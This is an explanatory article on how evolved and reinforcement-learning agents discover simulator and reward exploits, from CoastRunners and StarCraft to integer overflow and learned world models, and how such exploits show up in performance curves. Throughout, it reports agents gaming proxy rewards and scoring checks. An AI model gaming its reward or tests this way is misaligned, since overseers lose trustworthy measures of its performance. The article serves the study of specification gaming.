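# How evolved and reinforcement-learning agents suddenly discover physics and simulator exploits

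## What is a simulator exploit, and how does a training run come to find one?

A simulator exploit is a behaviour that scores well because of a fault or unintended mechanic in the environment where a program trains. The simulator is the software that computes what happens after each action, such as a physics engine, a video game, or a neural network that imitates either. The program can find the fault by chance, without needing to understand it, and the training process keeps the resulting behaviour because it scores well.

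Exploits appear in both evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning, and researchers have traded stories about them since at least the 1990s. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) wrote up 32 of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, chosen from 90 submissions. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) added 26 from machine learning more widely in *AI Finds A Way*, including 16 new first-hand accounts. Most of these stories start after the exploit has been found, when somebody watches a recording and sees what the program is really doing. Explaining how the program found the exploit requires knowing how a training run works.

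### An evolutionary run

An evolutionary algorithm works like breeding. Lehman and colleagues name its ingredients as replication, variation and selection, and illustrate them with a legged robot that should learn to walk. The algorithm evolves the robot's controller, which in the simplest case is a list of numbers that determines how the legs move.

The run starts with a population of, say, 100 controllers filled with random numbers. The simulator runs each one and measures how far the robot gets before it falls. That distance is the controller's fitness. The algorithm selects the fitter controllers as parents and copies them with small random changes, called mutations, often after mixing the numbers of two parents. The offspring replace the old population, which completes one generation. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, summarizes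 the procedure as a loop that gets candidates from the algorithm, evaluates them, returns their scores, and stops once the best score passes a required level.

Selection can be harsh or mild. Truncation selection keeps only the top fraction of the population, so the population often converges quickly and loses variety. Tournament selection draws small groups at random and keeps the fittest member of each, so a mediocre controller sometimes survives.

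This loop doesn't require the robots to walk. The algorithm receives only the 100 distances they covered, with no description of how they moved. If one controller walks the robot five metres and another triggers a collision error that throws it six metres, the algorithm ranks the second controller higher.

### A reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single program, the agent, through its own trials. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, which is a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. An episode runs from one reset of the environment to the next, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The learning algorithm periodically updates the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

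*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A boat on a grid track can move one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and an episode lasts 100 steps. To encourage the boat to complete laps, the designers put clockwise arrows on some cells and give it 3 points whenever it enters one in the arrow's direction.

An untrained agent moves more or less at random. Eventually it enters an arrow cell and collects 3 points, and the update makes that move more likely. But it can also score 3 points by backing off the cell and entering it again. Leike and colleagues point out that this shuttling earns as much as driving laps. An agent moving at random will shuttle by accident far more often than it completes a lap. Both learning algorithms they tried ended up moving back and forth on the track.

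They also measured net clockwise movement around the track, a second score that the agent never received. The score that a run optimises is called its proxy reward, and a separate score that the exploit cannot raise is called a clean reward. An agent that only shuttles back and forth earns the full proxy reward but a clean reward of about zero.

### Bad scores and weak environments

The shuttling boat obeys the rules of its environment, but other exploits break them. Dharna and colleagues distinguish the two kinds. In the first, the agent stays within the intended mechanics and the scoring rule is at fault. In the second, the scoring rule may be reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. Designers usually fix the first by rewriting the scoring rule and the second by repairing the environment. Lehman and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction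 for evolution, between "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging".

The best-known example of a bad score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would adequately reflect racing performance and included the game in an internal benchmark.

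The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Every part of the game worked as built, but the score alone does not explain the result. Dharna and colleagues observe that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or if there had been no lagoon. (They call CoastRunners an Atari game; OpenAI was running it through Universe, its own software for training agents.) No published training curve from the run is known, and Clark and Amodei do not say when the circling began, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the score rose gradually as the boat's timing improved or jumped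 when the boat first strayed into the lagoon.

Weak environments cause the exploits that look more like broken physics. In one case, called box surfing, hide-and-seek agents rode boxes across a simulated playground. In another, an evolutionary algorithm exploited a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert.

The border between bad scores and weak environments is blurry. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, produced an exploit of each kind. In one version, the designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents exploited this bad score by letting the shields recover and then shooting them again. In experiments without this extra reward, the agents ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and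 fought the battle competently for them. Dharna and colleagues classify this second exploit as a weak environment because the designers fixed it by changing the boundary logic. If the designers had penalised the handover instead, it would have been classified as a bad score, so the label depends partly on how the designers chose to fix the problem.

A person has to judge whether a behaviour is an exploit. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to earn reward than driving around the track. The reward signal doesn't contain that information, so a run's ordinary log of scores doesn't mark where legitimate play ends and the exploit begins, and someone has to define the exploit and then look for it.

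### What a performance curve plots

Most researchers still watch that log. A performance curve plots a measured score against training time, episodes or generations, and the same run can look abrupt or smooth depending on which score is plotted.

The example of the 100 robot controllers can be extended with invented numbers. Ordinary controllers move the robot 5 metres, but one mutant triggers a bug that throws it 50 metres. Selection keeps the ten best controllers and gives each ten offspring. The example assumes that offspring inherit the trick intact and nothing else improves.

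| Generation | Controllers using the exploit | Best score | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mutation | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mutant appears | 1 | 50 | 5.45 | 5 |
| One generation later | 10 | 50 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Two generations later | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best score jumps as soon as the mutant appears. The mean starts to rise next, and the median does not move until two generations after the jump. Real mutations would ruin some of the copies and slow this down, but the order would stay the same. Reporting only the median hides the early phase, and reporting only the best score makes one mutant look like a change in the whole population.

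In reinforcement learning the trouble comes more from averaging over runs. Researchers repeat a run with different seeds, the random starting numbers that make otherwise identical runs diverge. Leike and colleagues trained every agent with 20 seeds, dropped the worst quarter, and plotted the average of the remaining 15, smoothed over 100 episodes. Suppose that each of those 15 runs had leapt from nothing to the full score within one episode, but each at a different time. The average would then climb in fifteen steps of about 7 percent, and the smoothing would round the steps into a slope. So a gentle slope in a plot of this kind is compatible with an abrupt change in every single run. (It is equally compatible with fifteen gentle ones.)

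*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) favours plotting the median with a tolerance interval over the usual mean with a confidence interval, because it shows instability within a run and differences between runs more clearly. A tolerance interval spans a stated share of the runs, whereas a confidence interval shows only how uncertain the mean is. The confidence interval also narrows as researchers add seeds, so it can hide a few runs that jumped early. Picking the best of many settings also distorts the results. According to the same paper, if researchers ran 1,000 experiments that each tuned a standard algorithm, DQN, on a small control task, about 96 percent would over-report the average performance of the winning setting.

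It also matters whether the curve shows training or evaluation. During training, many agents take some actions at random to explore. Rainbow, one of the two algorithms in the grid experiments, began with purely random actions and reduced their share to 1 percent over the first 900,000 of its million steps. Such an agent's training curve can rise merely because it acts at random less often. An evaluation curve comes from separate test episodes, usually with little or no exploration. An exploit that needs an exact sequence of moves may therefore work in evaluation well before it succeeds regularly in training.

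### First occurrence, takeover and notice

"The agents suddenly discovered a bug" can refer to any of three events. First occurrence is when any agent in the run first performs the exploit, whether or not anyone sees it. Takeover is the period in which the exploit goes from being rare to being the agents' usual behaviour. Notice is when a researcher recognises the behaviour as an exploit.

The first time an agent uses an exploit is a single event, so it is sudden only in a trivial sense. Whether anything measurable led up to it is an open question. Researchers seldom record this first use, and it may not show up in the score, because a clumsy first attempt at an exploit can easily earn less than ordinary play.

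It is also hard to rule out that an exploit occurred before anyone noticed it. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from NetHack, a dungeon game, in which agents had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agents were scored as succeeding an unprecedented 40 percent of the time, but they were staying on the first level and eating a monster that causes hallucinations, until a nearby creature took on the Oracle's appearance and the reward check accepted it. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had not found this trick, and the researchers speculated that their own method explored more deeply. That is plausible, but the earlier runs show only that the trick never became common and that nobody noticed it. Agents in those runs may still have triggered it once or twice.

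Whether a takeover looks sudden depends on the time scale. In the robot example, it takes two generations. Someone watching each generation sees the exploit spread from one controller to ten and then to a hundred, but on a plot of a thousand generations the same change looks like a vertical line. A reinforcement-learning run usually has no population for the exploit to spread through, so takeover there means that the policy produces the exploit in a growing share of episodes.

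Notice depends on people, and it can lag far behind the other two. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the StarCraft experiments, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards "were going up" and that the team took this for normal progress. They saw the agents leaving the battlefield only when they looked at the behaviour. By his account, only the team's noticing was abrupt. His account comes without a published reward curve, so it relies on memory for how the takeover progressed.

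Peter Krcah evolved simulated bodies to jump, scoring each one by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some very tall creatures improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold. The gain was startling, but Krcah had to watch the creatures to learn how they had achieved it. They were long poles with a heavy head, and they kicked off and toppled head-first so that the foot swung high into the air. Lehman and colleagues illustrate the episode with pictures of the creature but give no scores by generation, so it is unclear whether the gain arrived in one generation or across fifty.

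Lehman and colleagues define "surprise" as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and treat it as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn of hindsight bias, the habit of overrating how predictable an event was once it has happened. Neither a researcher's astonishment at an exploit nor a later reader's sense that it was obvious is evidence of how quickly it spread. The exploit may have been spreading steadily for days before the researcher noticed it.

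## Which faults in simulators have agents exploited, and how does each work?

How an exploit shows up in the score depends largely on the fault behind it. A graded exploit raises the score a little even when the agent does it only a little, so training can improve it gradually and the score can climb smoothly, while an all-or-nothing exploit adds nothing until every step is in place. Hardly any of the cases below come with a performance curve, but knowing how the fault works gives some idea of what the curve should have looked like.

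### Errors in computing motion

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) is a film of simulated animals made of blocks, which Sims evolved to swim, walk and jump. According to Lehman and colleagues, some early swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly, which let them gain energy from errors in the simulator's arithmetic and swim at unrealistic speeds.

A physics simulator advances in small time steps and estimates where everything will be at the end of each one, a procedure called numerical integration. Sims first used a simple Euler method. The textbook version, explicit Euler, treats the velocity and force at the start of a step as constant until the end. This works well for slow movements, but a fast-moving part may slow down or turn round within a single step, and the program then carries it too far in the old direction.

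A weight on a spring shows how that error becomes energy. Let x be the weight's position, v its velocity, and ω the rate at which it oscillates. (At ω = 1 it completes one swing in about six seconds, and at ω = 50 about eight swings per second.) For a weight of mass 1, the spring pulls back with a force of ω²x. With a time step of h, explicit Euler computes

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy of the weight and spring together is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Putting the new values into this formula gives

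new E = ½(v − hω²x)² + ½ω²(x + hv)²

Multiplying out produces two cross terms, −hω²xv and +hω²xv, which cancel. The remaining terms add up to

new E = (1 + (ωh)²) × E

A frictionless spring should keep its energy constant, but the Euler method multiplies that energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where ω is the spring's angular frequency and h is the time step. The factor is the same at every point in the swing. On a graph of velocity v against ωx, where x is the displacement, the true motion is a circle whose squared radius is twice the energy per unit mass. Each Euler step moves along a tangent to the circle, so it ends outside the circle, at a higher energy.

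With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the growth depends on the rate of oscillation as follows.

| ω | Energy gained per step | Energy after one simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.01 times the start |
| 10 | 1% | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 4% | about 50 times |
| 50 | 25% | about 5 billion times |

The spring takes 1,000 steps to gain about 10 percent in energy at ω = 1, but only one step to gain 25 percent at ω = 50.

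This explains why fast twitching helped the creatures, and probably why they twitched small parts. A lighter weight on the same spring oscillates faster. Small parts could also accelerate faster in Sims's system, because the strength of a joint grew with the cross-section of the parts it connected, while their mass grew with volume. The swimmers were more complicated than a spring, so the table shows the kind of error they used but not its size.

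Water drag also removes energy from the spring, say 1 percent at each step. At ω = 10, the Euler error adds that 1 percent back, so a faster spring gains energy overall. A slower spring still loses energy, but less than it should, so even a modest twitch would carry a creature slightly further than real physics allows, and a slightly faster twitch would carry it further still.

That means the exploit can work to varying degrees, so selection could have improved it over many generations. Performance should rise smoothly and then more steeply, because the error grows with the square of the frequency and compounds from step to step. The steep part might look like a jump on a plot of a long run. No published curve from these runs is known, but Sims does point to a film called "Virtual Creature Bloopers", which shows outtakes of creatures that had found unexpected ways to cheat. He later switched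 to a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the time step.

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, using a commercial physics engine, generally with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve within one step. Errors accumulated until the body exploded and its parts flew off in random directions. A shorter step would have made the simulation more stable but slowed down every test.

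The engine issued warnings when a breakdown of this kind was close. Taylor and Massey counted the warnings for each creature and aborted its test once the count passed a threshold. They also checked for very high velocities, in case a body had already exploded. So there was a measurable signal other than the score, and it came early enough to act on within a single creature's test, which lasted 10 to 50 simulated seconds. They don't address whether the warnings also became more common over the generations, as creatures that moved violently spread.

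### Errors when things touch

Time steps also cause problems with collisions. Two solid objects can be apart at one step and overlapping at the next, because the simulator does not check in between. Many simulators then separate them with a temporary spring that pushes harder the deeper the overlap.

An object that presses slowly into such a spring gets back only the energy it put in. But an object that lands deep inside the ground between two time steps meets a spring that is already compressed, without having done any work to compress it. If the spring has stiffness k and the overlap has depth d, the object can gain up to ½kd² of energy. At a given speed, doubling the time step doubles the depth an object can reach before the spring pushes back, which quadruples the possible gain.

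Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that saved computing time by adjusting its time step to the size of the body. It used finer steps for robots with more cells, on the assumption that they would be less stable. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps long. The lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps and the simulator pushed them out, making the robots vibrate and move quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on ground contact and changed how the time step was calculated.

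There may have been early signs of this exploit. Losing one cell lengthens the time step a little, but it need not make the robot faster until the step is long enough for cells to sink into the ground. If the bodies shrank over many generations, the average number of cells would have started to fall before the score rose. This is a guess, because Lehman and colleagues show the finished robots but don't describe the order of events.

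Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault that leaves less room for gradual improvement. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, it triggered an error in the collision code and flew into the air. Corners that almost touch trigger nothing, which suggests that the exploit is all-or-nothing, at least until the first success. After that, selection could favour creatures that hit the corners more reliably or were thrown higher.

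In the video game NERO, players train a squad of robots that evolve while the game runs, and they can put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine underneath. Lehman and colleagues write that the robots evolved the wiggle consistently, which suggests that it was easy to reach from ordinary movement, since a rare accident would not recur so dependably. (The hide-and-seek agents, whose training curves do survive, also found contact errors, in the physics engine MuJoCo.)

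### Numbers too large for the program

Computers usually store a number in a fixed amount of space. A 16-bit counter, for example, holds values from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to 65,535 returns it to 0. This is called overflow, and it can cause a terrible result to be scored as perfect.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop planes as they land on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to that cable. A good controller stops the plane quickly without overstressing the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced controllers that scored nearly perfectly, even with heavy bombers.

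The controllers were creating an enormous force. The number became too large to store and rolled over, so the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Zero force meant no stress, and no stress meant a perfect score. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but numbers in the standard floating-point format overflow to infinity. Rolling over to zero is typical of integers, so the program may have converted the force to an integer at some point.)

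Braking harder increases the stress and lowers the score, right up to the force at which the number overflows. A search that improved gentle controllers in small steps would therefore move away from the fault. But the first generation consists of controllers filled with random numbers, and one of these can already brake hard enough to cause the overflow. This would explain why the near-perfect scores came so early. It also means that a curve of the best score would include almost no generations from before the search found the exploit.

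Feldt became suspicious soon after the exploit appeared, because the score was too good for such a hard problem. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he turned to the physics simulator.

In the same year, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a board without edges. Most submitted conventional search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network. Its output units used an exponential function, which let it choose squares from a huge range of coordinates.

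Evolution produced a network that won many games by opening with a move very far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The fault was in the opponents' software, but the opponents were part of the network's environment, which determined what happened after each move.

A program that uses one byte per square would need about 64 megabytes for a board of 8,000 by 8,000, a lot of memory for a computer of that period. A move only 100 squares away adds little to the opponent's memory use and wastes the agent's turn. Against any single opponent, the exploit is therefore all-or-nothing. Across many opponents, the win rate might rise in steps as the moves get more distant, because each program would run out of memory at a different distance.

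The exponential function also makes the exploit easier to reach, because adding 7 to the input of such a unit multiplies its output by about 1,100. A moderate change in the network's weights could therefore replace an ordinary move with a fatal one. Lehman and colleagues don't report how many generations the exploit took to evolve.

### Missing limits

Some simulators contain no arithmetic errors but still allow something their designers never considered. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm that searched for arrangements with low energy under this model placed all the atoms at the same point.

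In one collaboration with physicists, the model had no rule against atoms sharing a position, and a search algorithm got an excellent score by placing them in the same spot. The physicists added the rule, but the next search found another high-scoring arrangement that broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration. The model had presumably worked well for arrangements a physicist would think of trying, but the algorithm's search was not limited to those.

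Benchmarks for walking robots usually end the episode when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and helps the robot learn, because a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor would otherwise collect penalties that counted against its good steps.

In 2024 work, Batra and colleagues deliberately removed this cutoff from a humanoid benchmark. Their algorithm, PPGA, tries to find as many different gaits as possible and sorts them by the proportion of time each foot spends on the ground. The researchers had assumed that zero for both feet was impossible. With the cutoff gone, the humanoid immediately fell over and moved along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues retell the episode with an account from the researchers.

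The simulated body could always have moved this way, but under the usual rule every attempt would have ended with the fall, before sliding could earn any reward. Removing the cutoff opened up a range of behaviours at once, so a jump in results after such a change would reflect the new rules as much as anything the algorithm had learned.

A six-legged robot reached a similar solution in work that Antoine Cully and colleagues published in 2015. They wanted a large set of gaits that a real robot could use after losing a leg or a motor. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of the fastest gait found so far for each combination of foot contacts. It found a gait even for the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had not expected. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

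The scoring also ignored the first few tenths of a second, to measure the steady gait without the influence of the starting position. The robot could therefore use its feet while turning over and still score zero for foot contact.

Whether either gait is an exploit is debatable. Lehman and colleagues list elbow walking among unexpected but valid solutions, separate from the bugs, which seems fair. As far as the accounts show, both simulators computed the movement correctly, and Batra's team removed the limit to see what would happen. The gaits would clearly be exploits if a designer had wanted upright walking and relied on the simulator to enforce it.

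Dharna and colleagues treat the resemblance between the two robots as a sign that reinforcement learning and evolution routinely find similar exploits. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it may appear, because both algorithms were instructed to cover every combination of foot contacts, including no contact at all.

Archives of this kind also change what "sudden" can mean, because a new behaviour can fill an empty slot without taking over the population. An elbow-walker competes only within its own slot, so it does not have to displace faster walkers, and its gait never becomes the usual behaviour of the run. A program can log the exact moment when the first elbow-walker fills the slot.

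Designers can also put a limit in the wrong place. In a follow-up to experiments in which a robot arm moved a small box around a table, Ecarlat and colleagues disabled the arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected that the arm would only be able to push the box clumsily. MAP-Elites found a way to strike the box so that the impact forced the fingers apart and left the box held firmly between them. The restriction blocked only the gripper's own movement, so force from outside could still open it.

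### Simulators that are themselves learned

In all these cases, a person wrote a faulty rule or left out a necessary one. A neural network that imitates a game has no written rules, so its faults are errors in its predictions. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside such a network and then tested it in the real game.

The game was a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about one minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages above 750 over 100 consecutive games.

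Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next set of numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the current set, its own running memory and the agent's action. This second network then replaced the game, and an evolutionary algorithm used it to train a small controller with only 1,088 adjustable parameters.

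In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing a single shot in some games. It could also move in ways that made a fireball vanish as it formed, which can't happen in the real Doom. The network simulating the game had learned what usually happens during random play, so it predicted badly when the agent moved in unusual ways.

Giving the controller the predicting network's running memory as an input made the problem worse. Ha and Schmidhuber liken this to giving a player access to all the internal states of a game engine. The controller could respond to quantities that nobody playing the real game would see.

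To make the learned game harder to exploit, the researchers varied a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, with survival in the learned game as the proxy reward, then tested it in 100 real games, with survival there as the clean reward.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
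|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, random play in the real game scored 210 ± 108, and the best entry on a public leaderboard averaged 820 ± 58.

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the time limit in the learned game but did no better than random play in the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the agent trained at 0.10 as worse than random, but the 17-step difference is small compared with the spread of the scores. The agent trained at 1.15, where the learned game was harder than the real one, did best in the real game. At 1.30 the learned game was harder still, and the agent's average in the real game fell, although its results varied less.

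At a temperature of 0.10, the score is near-perfect because the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, rather than because fireballs vanish. The network's predictions are nearly fixed and never switch to the outcome in which a fireball forms, so any controller would survive most games. A performance curve from that run should therefore have started close to the top and stayed there. The table cannot show how much of the gap at other temperatures came from the controller's learned trick.

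The table also gives only one result per temperature, from the end of training, so it does not show when the trick appeared or how fast it spread. The trick could well have developed gradually, since an agent that suppressed one fireball in ten would live slightly longer on average than one that suppressed none, and the evolutionary algorithm could build on that advantage.

### How the stories were collected

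Apart from the learned Doom game and the exploding creatures, nearly everything above comes from the two collections of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for digital evolution, made the people behind each selected story co-authors, and describe the result as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues advertised on social media and through their own networks, and approached researchers who had already told them a suitable story, for instance over drinks at a conference. The anecdotes that were not new came from published papers, interviews and posts.

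Neither collection includes a performance curve for any of the cases described here. Lehman and colleagues illustrate their cases with pictures and link to videos, while the hip-sliding humanoid is described from memory, without scores.

In one anecdote from 1996, David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm towards a target. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and discovered that the modification had disabled its main motor, and that the arm was instead whipping its elbow around so that inertia turned the whole robot. Slow progress exposed this fault, so slowdowns are worth investigating as well as sudden rises in the score.

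The editors gathered these stories in a way that favours abrupt ones. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially where the behaviour might seem unsafe, and attached a sample anecdote to show the length, detail and "surprise factor" they wanted. A researcher who sees an exploit develop gradually over a week and fixes it has little reason to respond, while one who opens a video after a month and finds a robot walking on its elbows has a good story, even if the gait took the whole month to develop. The collections therefore contain many exploits that researchers noticed suddenly, but they are poor evidence of how often exploits first occurred or took over without a gradual build-up.

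The stories also leave out every exploit that nobody noticed and every run in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. The stories show that many research groups have run into it, but they can't be used to calculate a rate. Ordinary papers don't supply one either, because by convention they report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, and the exploit was usually a distraction from the research question.

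Taylor and Massey were describing an engineering project and had no interest in collecting surprises, so their account is a useful check on how common simulator failures are. They treat these failures as a routine nuisance. After trying several physics engines, they expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need stability checks, whichever engine it used. This supports the view that evolving creatures often run into simulator faults, at least with the engines available around 2000.

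## Why can a score stay flat for a long time and then jump?

A simple calculation can partly make up for the missing performance curves. In a run that finds an all-or-nothing exploit, some time passes before the exploit first occurs, and then it becomes the dominant behavior. Simple assumptions about these two stages are enough to produce a flat score followed by a jump, even though the training program does the same thing at every step.

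This section uses one invented example throughout. An agent normally scores 8,000 points per episode. An exploit gives 1,000,000 points, and an agent that plays normally finds it by chance once in a million episodes. The training program runs 10,000 episodes, updates the agent and repeats. The real Q\*bert bug gave points on a similar scale.

### Waiting for the first hit

If an agent has probability p of finding the exploit by chance in each episode, its chance of missing it in all n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small.

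In the example, each batch of 10,000 episodes has about a 1 percent chance of containing a hit, so the mean wait is about 100 updates. But the wait varies widely between runs that differ only in their random seeds. About 5 percent of runs get their first hit within 5 updates, and half get it by update 69. After 300 updates, or 3 million episodes, about 5 percent still have none, since the chance of no hit by then is about e^(−3).

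If p stays constant, the expected wait also doesn't get shorter as a run goes on. A run that has gone 300 updates without a hit still has to wait another 100 on average, the same as a run that has just started. The score before the first hit therefore doesn't help predict when the exploit will arrive. A precursor to the first hit can exist only if p changes during the run and something measurable changes with it.

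### How the exploit spreads

Suppose that a share x of the population uses the exploit and scores a, while the rest score b. Under selection in proportion to payoff, each individual leaves copies in proportion to its score, so the share in the next generation is

new x = ax / (ax + b(1 − x))

The share of the others is b(1 − x) divided by the same total. Dividing one share by the other gives the odds of the exploit, x/(1 − x), and the total cancels:

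new odds = (a/b) × old odds

Goldberg and Deb (1991) derived this as the exact solution for this kind of selection in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. The solution agreed well with their simulation of 200 individuals, one of which started out 1.5 times as fit as the others.

Let k be the natural logarithm of a/b. The logarithm of the odds then grows by k per generation. If time is continuous, its rate of change is k, and by the chain rule that rate is also dx/dt divided by x(1 − x). Therefore

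dx/dt = kx(1 − x)

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is an S-shaped curve. It includes the factor x because only existing users of the exploit can pass it on, and the factor 1 − x because they can only displace non-users. While the exploit is rare, its share grows exponentially. Growth is fastest at a share of one half, then slows as fewer non-users remain.

The example has a payoff ratio of 125, so selection on raw scores would take the exploit from 0.01 percent of episodes to 1.2 percent in one generation and 61 percent in the next. Many training methods limit such gains, so the rest of the example assumes that the odds of using the exploit only double at each update. The exploit first appears in one episode in 10,000, and 2^13 is 8,192, so half the episodes use it after about 13 updates.

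The table shows each batch's score from the first hit onward. It includes the interquartile mean, which is the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends it over the median for comparing algorithms across runs and tasks. This table uses it for the episodes within a single batch.

| Updates after first hit | Share using the exploit | Mean score | Interquartile mean | Median |
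|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 8,100 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 0.08% | 8,800 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 7 | 1.3% | 20,500 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 9.3% | 100,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 13 | 45% | 455,000 | 405,000 | 8,000 |
| 14 | 62% | 624,000 | 744,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 17 | 93% | 930,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The exploit reaches 1 percent of episodes after about 7 updates, which raises the mean score to 17,920, more than double its normal value. The median doesn't change until update 14, when it jumps to a million in a single step. The interquartile mean isn't affected until the exploit reaches a quarter of the episodes, so it gives barely more warning than the median.

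The choice of axis also affects how sudden the jump looks. On a linear axis that runs to a million, the doubling of the mean at update 7 raises the curve by about 1 percent of the plot's height, which few people would notice. On a logarithmic axis, the same data show a steady climb from about update 5. That would give someone watching the plot about a week's notice if each update took a day, but only a few minutes' if each took a minute.

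*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) describes a real run that alternates between waiting and takeover in this way, although it involves no exploit. The population was 250 strings of 30 bits, each divided into three blocks of ten, and a string's fitness was the number of blocks set correctly. The best and average fitness both stayed at 0 until about generation 20, when one string got a block right and its descendants took over. A string with two correct blocks appeared around generation 60, and the population had settled at the new level by generation 70. A string with all three blocks correct appeared around generation 170, and its descendants had spread by about generation 200.

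Only one of the roughly 1.07 billion possible strings is perfect. Finding it by drawing 250 random strings per generation would take more than 4 million generations on average. Evolution took only 170 generations because it could keep each correct block while searching for the next.

### Why policy gradient starts more slowly

Policy gradient methods, which have no population to copy from, adjust the agent's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. In the simplest case the agent chooses between the exploit and ordinary play, and a single parameter z sets the probability of the exploit through a softmax, the usual formula for turning numbers into probabilities:

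x = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Let D be the difference in reward between the exploit and ordinary play. The expected reward rises by D for every unit of x, and x rises by x(1 − x) for every unit of z. So the gradient of the expected reward with respect to z is Dx(1 − x), and the method moves z at a speed proportional to that. But moving z changes x only at the rate x(1 − x), so the same factor enters a second time:

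dx/dt = cx²(1 − x)²

Here c is the learning rate times D. For a rare behaviour, the growth rate is now roughly proportional to x² instead of x. An exploit used one time in 10,000 therefore grows 10,000 times more slowly than an exploit used one time in 100. Under the logistic equation, it would grow only 100 times more slowly.

In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compare the two equations for any number of actions. They find that softmax policy gradient has an extra factor equal to the action's own probability, which makes it slow to bring back an action it has nearly abandoned. Their algorithm removes this factor with a one-line change.

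*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces the slow start to the agent generating its own training data. A rare action seldom appears in the data, so the agent seldom learns from it. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, however unlikely the learner was to produce it. This removes the extra delay in learning rare actions, and the plateaus in the paper's small example disappear.

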